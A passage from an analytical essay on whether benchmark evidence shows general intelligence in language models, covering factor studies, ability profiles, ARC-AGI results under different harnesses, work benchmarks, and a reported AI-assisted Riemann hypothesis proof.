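Krakauer thinks the share was highest when every developer was taking the same approach, training bigger networks on more text. It then fell as some developers began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

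This is plausible, but the last row is very weak evidence for it because it contains only four models. To see what chance can produce, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation. With seven models and four tests, about 5% of the shuffles gave a share of 64% or more. Four models would reach that figure by chance more often. The result is therefore compatible with either no general factor or a strong one. Nor is 64% low by human standards, since four human tests with typical correlations would give about the same share.

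The drop between the two middle periods, from 92% to 77% on the five-test battery, is somewhat better supported, with seven models in each period. Specialisation could explain the drop. Saturation could too, because chance differences among near-perfect scores lower a test's correlations with the other tests.

### Code and knowledge

Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. If that were typical, knowing how well a model programs would barely help predict how much it knows.

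The correlation of 0.04 is weak evidence because only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks in that comparison. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result also seems surprisingly low, given that the correlation between HumanEval and ordinary MMLU was at least 0.76 across 19 models even after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

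He also subtracted the general factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. It leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on another. For five tests with equal weights, this alone would make the average correlation −0.25. The more interesting result is that competition mathematics still went with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests some specialisation within the general factor.

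### Size, shared text and familiar tests

Like release date, size can raise all of a model's scores. Bigger models tend to do better on everything. Across 577 models, the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, and Ilić and Gignac estimate that size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in that factor.

Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the usual statistical methods confuse a model's size with its ability. These methods were designed for people, whose brains don't differ tenfold in number of neurons. His alternative assumes that size affects a model's abilities, which then affect its scores, with some measurement error. It fitted the leaderboard data better and no longer produced the dominant factor, which appeared to reflect size. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately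 than methods based on size and overall scores.

The general factor could still be real. If larger networks become better at many things at once, size may be a cause of general ability. But an observer who already knows that a model is one of the largest, or when it was released, learns less from its fluency.

Developers also train their models on much of the same internet text. A developer who collects more and better text will improve a model at both law and chemistry, even if learning law does nothing for its chemistry. Krakauer mentions that developers tune their models to popular benchmarks, and a company with the money to prepare its model for one usually prepares it for all of them. The scores then correlate for the same reason that a pupil with private tutors in every subject gets good marks in all of them, and they are a poor guide to how the model would do in a subject it had not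 been prepared for.

### Why the human pattern may not carry over

Even in people, a general factor doesn't have to come from a single general ability. Spearman thought that something like mental energy lay behind it. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern could arise if each test drew on a sample of many small, independent processes. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlapped. If test A uses a random fraction p_A of equally important processes and test B uses a fraction p_B, the expected correlation is:

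$$r = \sqrt{p_A \, p_B}$$

If each test uses half of the processes, the correlation between tests is 0.5, close to the human average. So language models made up of many narrow mechanisms would still show positive correlations between all the tests if the tests shared enough of those mechanisms.

Human abilities also go together partly because people use one to develop another. An adult who knows a lot of history has almost certainly been able to store new memories, since that is how people learn history. The same inference fails for a language model, because it gets its knowledge from training and its weights normally stay fixed afterward. It can know a lot of history and still be unable to store what a user told it yesterday.

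The Flynn effect shows that correlations within one group of people can mislead even about another group of people. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* (2024) describes this effect as a worldwide rise in IQ scores over about 70 years. Scores rose a lot on tests of abstract reasoning, such as completing a pattern, but hardly at all on a test of general information. Within a generation, people who are better at abstract reasoning also tend to know more. Someone who relied on this correlation to compare two generations would have expected knowledge to rise much more than it did. Correlations found in people may be even less reliable for models, which differ from people far more than one generation differs from the next.

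Finally, a factor covers only the tests that went into it. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, distinguishes what a benchmark covers from how far its results allow us to generalise. Good scores on legal questions fit the description "good at legal reasoning", but they fit "good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied" equally well. The two descriptions lead to different predictions about how well a model would write a legal memo that requires finding the current law. More questions of the same kind wouldn't show which description is right.

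If every model scores zero on a test, that test can't contribute to a general factor, because its scores don't vary and so can't correlate with scores on other tests. Factor studies can therefore miss an ability that all models lack.

### The ability profile of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Testing each ability separately avoids the need to infer one from another. Hendrycks and colleagues did this using a definition of AGI based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides broad human abilities, such as reasoning and memory, into narrower ones. The theory comes from a century of studies of how people's test scores correlate. The table gives two models' scores out of ten for each ability.

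| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

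GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which are easy to show in a text conversation, but only 28 of the 70 points for other abilities. Someone who estimated those other abilities from a conversation would have greatly overestimated them.

Yet GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, and results like this produce a positive manifold across models. Abilities can therefore go together across models even while each model's own profile is very uneven by human standards. The argument from fluency depends on an even profile within a model, but the factor studies provide evidence only about how models compare with one another.

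The scores for GPT-5 are more than a year old, and newer models may have filled some of the gaps. Hendrycks and colleagues graded only these two models. The researchers describe tasks rather than giving a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a newer model, but different graders may reach different totals.

### Objections to a human checklist

One objection is about construct validity. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a century of research on people can't establish that the adapted questions measure the same property in a language model. For example, repeating a list of digits backwards tests a person's working memory because the person can no longer see or hear the digits, but a model has the list in its prompt throughout.

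*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) raises the possibility that applying the human theory to language models is a category error. But the profile can serve as a checklist even if models' abilities don't form the human hierarchy. If an adult can remember a conversation from last week and a model can't, the model lacks something the adult has, whatever theory put the task on the list. The objection is stronger when a few questions stand for a whole ability, because choosing those questions relies on how people's abilities go together.

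The total score is harder to defend than the profile. Adding the points assumes that a point for speed is worth as much as a point for reasoning, and that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Reynolds treats these as separate assumptions, and equal weights don't justify either. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90 and still have severe amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes how the scores are combined, because a severe gap in one ability can impair the whole system. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 a total of zero because at least one of its scores is zero.

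Researchers also disagree about whether software can fill a gap in a model's abilities. Developers often make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by putting long records into its prompt, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. In their view, long prompts are costly and won't be enough for work that builds on days or weeks of experience. Krakauer takes nearly the opposite view, comparing a model tested without its tools to an educated person tested without being allowed to write anything down.

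Krakauer's comparison is fair if the question is what a product can do, since a system that reliably looks up last week's conversation is as useful for many purposes as one that remembers it. But a notebook adds to a person's existing ability to learn from experience, which GPT-5 lacked. To find out whether a fluent system can learn on the job, an observer has to watch it work for a few days with the tools it will normally have.

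## Performance on unfamiliar tasks and on paid work

If fluent models have general intelligence near the human level, they should be able to learn tasks unlike those in their training data and do most of the computer work that employers pay for. Researchers have tested both predictions, and models now do far better on unfamiliar tasks than they did in the spring of 2026.

### Puzzles with unpublished answers

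Chollet published the first version of his ARC test, ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid contains blue outlines, and in the second, the closed outlines are filled with yellow while the open ones stay empty. The new grid might contain ten outlines in unfamiliar shapes, and one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

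Recall helps little because each puzzle has its own rule, and ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps the puzzles used for official scores off the internet. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object, so training on more law or chemistry doesn't help a model. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. With either version, a developer can still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them.

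People do well on these puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved every puzzle in the final set. ARC Prize had selected that set, so the 100% solve rate is not a typical person's score. If ten people try a puzzle that only 40% of people can solve, at least two will succeed about 95% of the time.

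In the 2025 competition, 1,455 teams worked on systems for ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize reports a best score of 24%. By July 2026, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The two ARC-AGI-2 scores aren't directly comparable because the competition strictly limits computing power, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. Opus 5 roughly matched the two people tested on ARC-AGI-1, and it may well have beaten most individuals on ARC-AGI-2.

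### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with 135 games, some public and the others wholly or partly private (ddxgz, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). The player gets a screen and some controls but no explanation of the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to move around to find out what the guards do. A model with a large store of solutions would have to work out what the problem was before it could use any of them.

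Leading models could hardly play at first. The table lists their scores with ARC Prize's standard setup, in rough order of release. Thezvi reported the last figure, for Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |

OpenAI thought the setup was partly to blame for the low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so its trouble with these small games was puzzling. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from one move to the next and another that condenses a long session so that the model can continue it. In one game, no leading model had got past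 the first level with the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. It lets a model carry notes forward, but the model has to decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness adds the features that the model's developer designed for long sessions, including the two that OpenAI wanted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

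| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's worst score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. The best Provider Adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a widespread comparison, which The Next Web had also made, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable score for Astra is 62.7%.

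ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The higher score is more relevant to judging whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, because human players could remember their recent thoughts without having to rely on notes. The added features are also useful for any long task and contain no information about the games. The 37-point gap is evidence of a narrower weakness, which is that Astra often doesn't record what it will need later.

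A custom agent is different, because its designers can study the public games and build what those games require. One such agent, Tycho, scored 100% on the public set in July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Tycho's designers deserve some of the credit for that result.

The spring models did poorly whichever side of the dispute is right. Even if better settings had tripled GPT-5.5's score, as they did for Sol, it would have stayed below 2%. GPT-5.5 could already converse and program fluently, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that it could pick up a simple new game.

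### What Astra's games show

ARC Prize also counted how many actions Astra needed. About 500 members of the public had played the games before the launch, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

ARC Prize had expected the opposite, that even an AI that could finish the games would need much more exploration than a person. The failed forecast is relevant because one would also expect a model made of many narrow mechanisms to explore clumsily when none of them fitted. Astra's notes also suggest that it is not such a model. It invented a shorthand for each game's objects, rules and plans. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote a program for navigating the maze, then others for fighting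 guards, predicting patrols, and comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen. All this is hard to explain as the retrieval of stored solutions.

The action counts, however, don't include what Astra learned in training. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from recalling them, but a developer can still give it extensive practice on similar ones. If OpenAI did this, Astra's quick progress would be weaker evidence of general learning, though people also have years of experience with other games. In Musser's article, Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, says a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than people do and wouldn't need vast computing power for simple requests. Astra isn't close to that, since even if its $19,000 had covered all 135 games, the cost would have been about $140 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each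 game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize said when it launched the games that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still holds that view. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are small, their goals are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as making the same demands as real tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. Both positions can be right, because a system that can't cope with novelty in a small game is unlikely to cope with it in an office, but one that succeeds in the game might still fail in the office.

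### Paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and the company has a test of such work, GDPval, that would be a natural way to support its claims about Astra. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, so it is unclear whether the model meets the Charter's standard.

For GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a person's without knowing which was which. At launch, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the person's in just under half of the comparisons. The tasks suit language models quite well because the instructions contain everything needed, and the model doesn't have to question a client or revise its work after complaints.

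The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in the same autumn, tests AI systems on 240 whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields including animation, architecture and game design. Each system gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

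The two launch results came from models of about the same period, so the gap between nearly half and 2.5% must come mostly from differences in the kind of work and the standard of success. Someone who saw only the GDPval figure could have badly overestimated how many whole jobs those models could do. Both figures are too old to use as estimates for Astra or Fable 5.2.

OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain doesn't measure how either model compares with a professional.

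### Finished work and partial credit

Much office work involves moving between programs. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does, without a special connection to each one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of this ability, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

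A score of 72.6% doesn't necessarily mean that a model finished 72.6% of the tasks. If a test gives credit for partly finished work, the share of tasks that the model completed could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. Suppose each task has m equally important steps and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. Then:

$$\text{average partial credit} = q, \qquad \text{share fully completed} = q^m$$

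| Average partial credit | Completed, 5 steps | Completed, 10 steps | Completed, 20 steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A spreadsheet that is 80% right may be of some use to an employer if someone else can find and fix the errors, but a tax form or bank transfer that is only partly right is of very little use.

The same problem affects Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on partial credit, at about 5% of the cost per task. A lead in partial credit doesn't show which model finished more assignments.

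Other recent tests are stricter. AA-AnalystAgent uses questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts. This is a much stricter standard than that of a demonstration, where one success in many attempts is enough. The model probably answers some questions reliably and others hardly ever, but if every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its score would imply about 91% accuracy on each attempt.

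Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. Without the pass rates, a reader can't tell whether that means more than 10% compared with 5%, or more than 80% compared with 40%.

All of these figures for GPT-6.2 Astra come from the company that sells it. thezvi, in *AI #197*, found the model a step back in usefulness and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. One commentator's preference is weak evidence about professional work in general, but it is a reason to seek clients' verdicts as well as benchmark scores.

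### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians regarded as the most important open problem in their field. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. Those points determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given number.

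Alpöge released the proof not as an ordinary paper but as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

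The comparison with Mathlib's statement matters because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the theorem in the code, which might not be the theorem people care about. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet reported checking that the two match, but the two communities had described such a check. The same newspaper's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* calls the verification as close to a confirmation as anyone can offer for now.

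The proof of the Riemann hypothesis isn't yet established mathematical knowledge. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto thinks it is very probably correct but that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The Clay Mathematics Institute will award its $1 million prize for a solution only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

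Claude also didn't work alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a version of the problem he understood. In a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end and admits he isn't yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, so he couldn't have supplied those parts just by correcting Claude's mistakes.

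Recall can't explain the result either, since nobody had published a proof. In March, Terence Tao had said that the problem would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing fields. Forecasters had given a 10% chance that any more of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The result should greatly surprise anyone who still thought language models could only rearrange familiar arguments.

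The proof is much weaker evidence of breadth. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part scale in 2025, so a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis gains no points there. A person who can do such work can almost certainly also organise a wedding, but we expect this because of what we know about people, and it may not hold for models. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding.

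Mathematics suits current training methods especially well because a model can propose thousands of flawed arguments and Lean will reject every one, both during training and when a mathematician uses the model. No program can check a wedding plan in the same way. But Claude models also write software, discuss poems and play unfamiliar games, unlike a specialised machine such as Deep Blue, so the proof is a very strong result in one area from models whose abilities were already broad.

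### Driving lessons

Elon Musk responded to the proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". According to NDTV (2026), he pointed out that no car could yet drive itself anywhere a person could, which is known as level-5 autonomy. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have billions of hours of driving data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

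Driverless cars already carry paying customers, as some readers objected, but only in certain areas, so they don't meet LeCun's standard. Another reader remarked that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This is a better objection, because a learner driver already knows how objects move and what pedestrians tend to do. But the ability to reuse such experience in a new task is a large part of general intelligence. Counting all of the teenager's experience would make LeCun's comparison fairer, and the teenager would still have needed far less data than the machines.

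LeCun's objection works well against Musk's use of the word "superintelligence" and against any definition of general intelligence that includes physical skills. It is weaker against the claim that models can do most *computer-based* intellectual work. It also combines evidence from different systems. The software in a driverless car isn't Claude, so its failures are only indirect evidence about Claude.

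Supporters of AGI claims can make the same mistake in the other direction, by crediting one system with the best results of several. AGI Society points out that OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it shouldn't be counted as Astra's own result.

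### What Astra has passed, failed and never tried

AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the many tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence and found that no test is generally accepted. The table gives some of the evidence.

| Test | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
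| OSWorld 2.0, computer use | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam, professional assignments | 59.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools, expert questions | 57.2% |
| Turing's imitation game | Only from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test, creating something its designers can't account for | Only from earlier GPT models |

In the table, FrontierMath and, with the Provider Adapter, ARC-AGI-3 come closest to clear passes. The three scores between 57% and 73% are hard to call failures, because these tests have no agreed pass mark and an ordinary adult would get very few of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam right. The last two rows use results from Astra's predecessors. Astra would probably do at least as well, but this could easily be tested instead of guessed.

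Researchers have also proposed tests that no score in the table can replace. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the Coffee Test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Astra would need a robot to attempt this. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the Employment Test, which would measure how many ordinary jobs a machine could do. That is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI, and none of the benchmarks above covers more than a small part of it.

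Existing results are relevant to some of the ten tasks Marcus and Brundage proposed. One task is to master a new video game within hours. Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 makes this more plausible, although commercial games are much larger and often need quick reactions. Another is to translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence that it could do this, but the task covers *arbitrary* proofs from the literature, so testers would have to choose a varied sample. A third is to write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, which the stricter legal benchmarks test in part.

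Marcus and Brundage require eight successes out of ten, so a system that fails three tasks can't pass. Until someone tests a single model on all ten tasks under agreed conditions, a task that the model has never tried counts as neither a success nor a failure.
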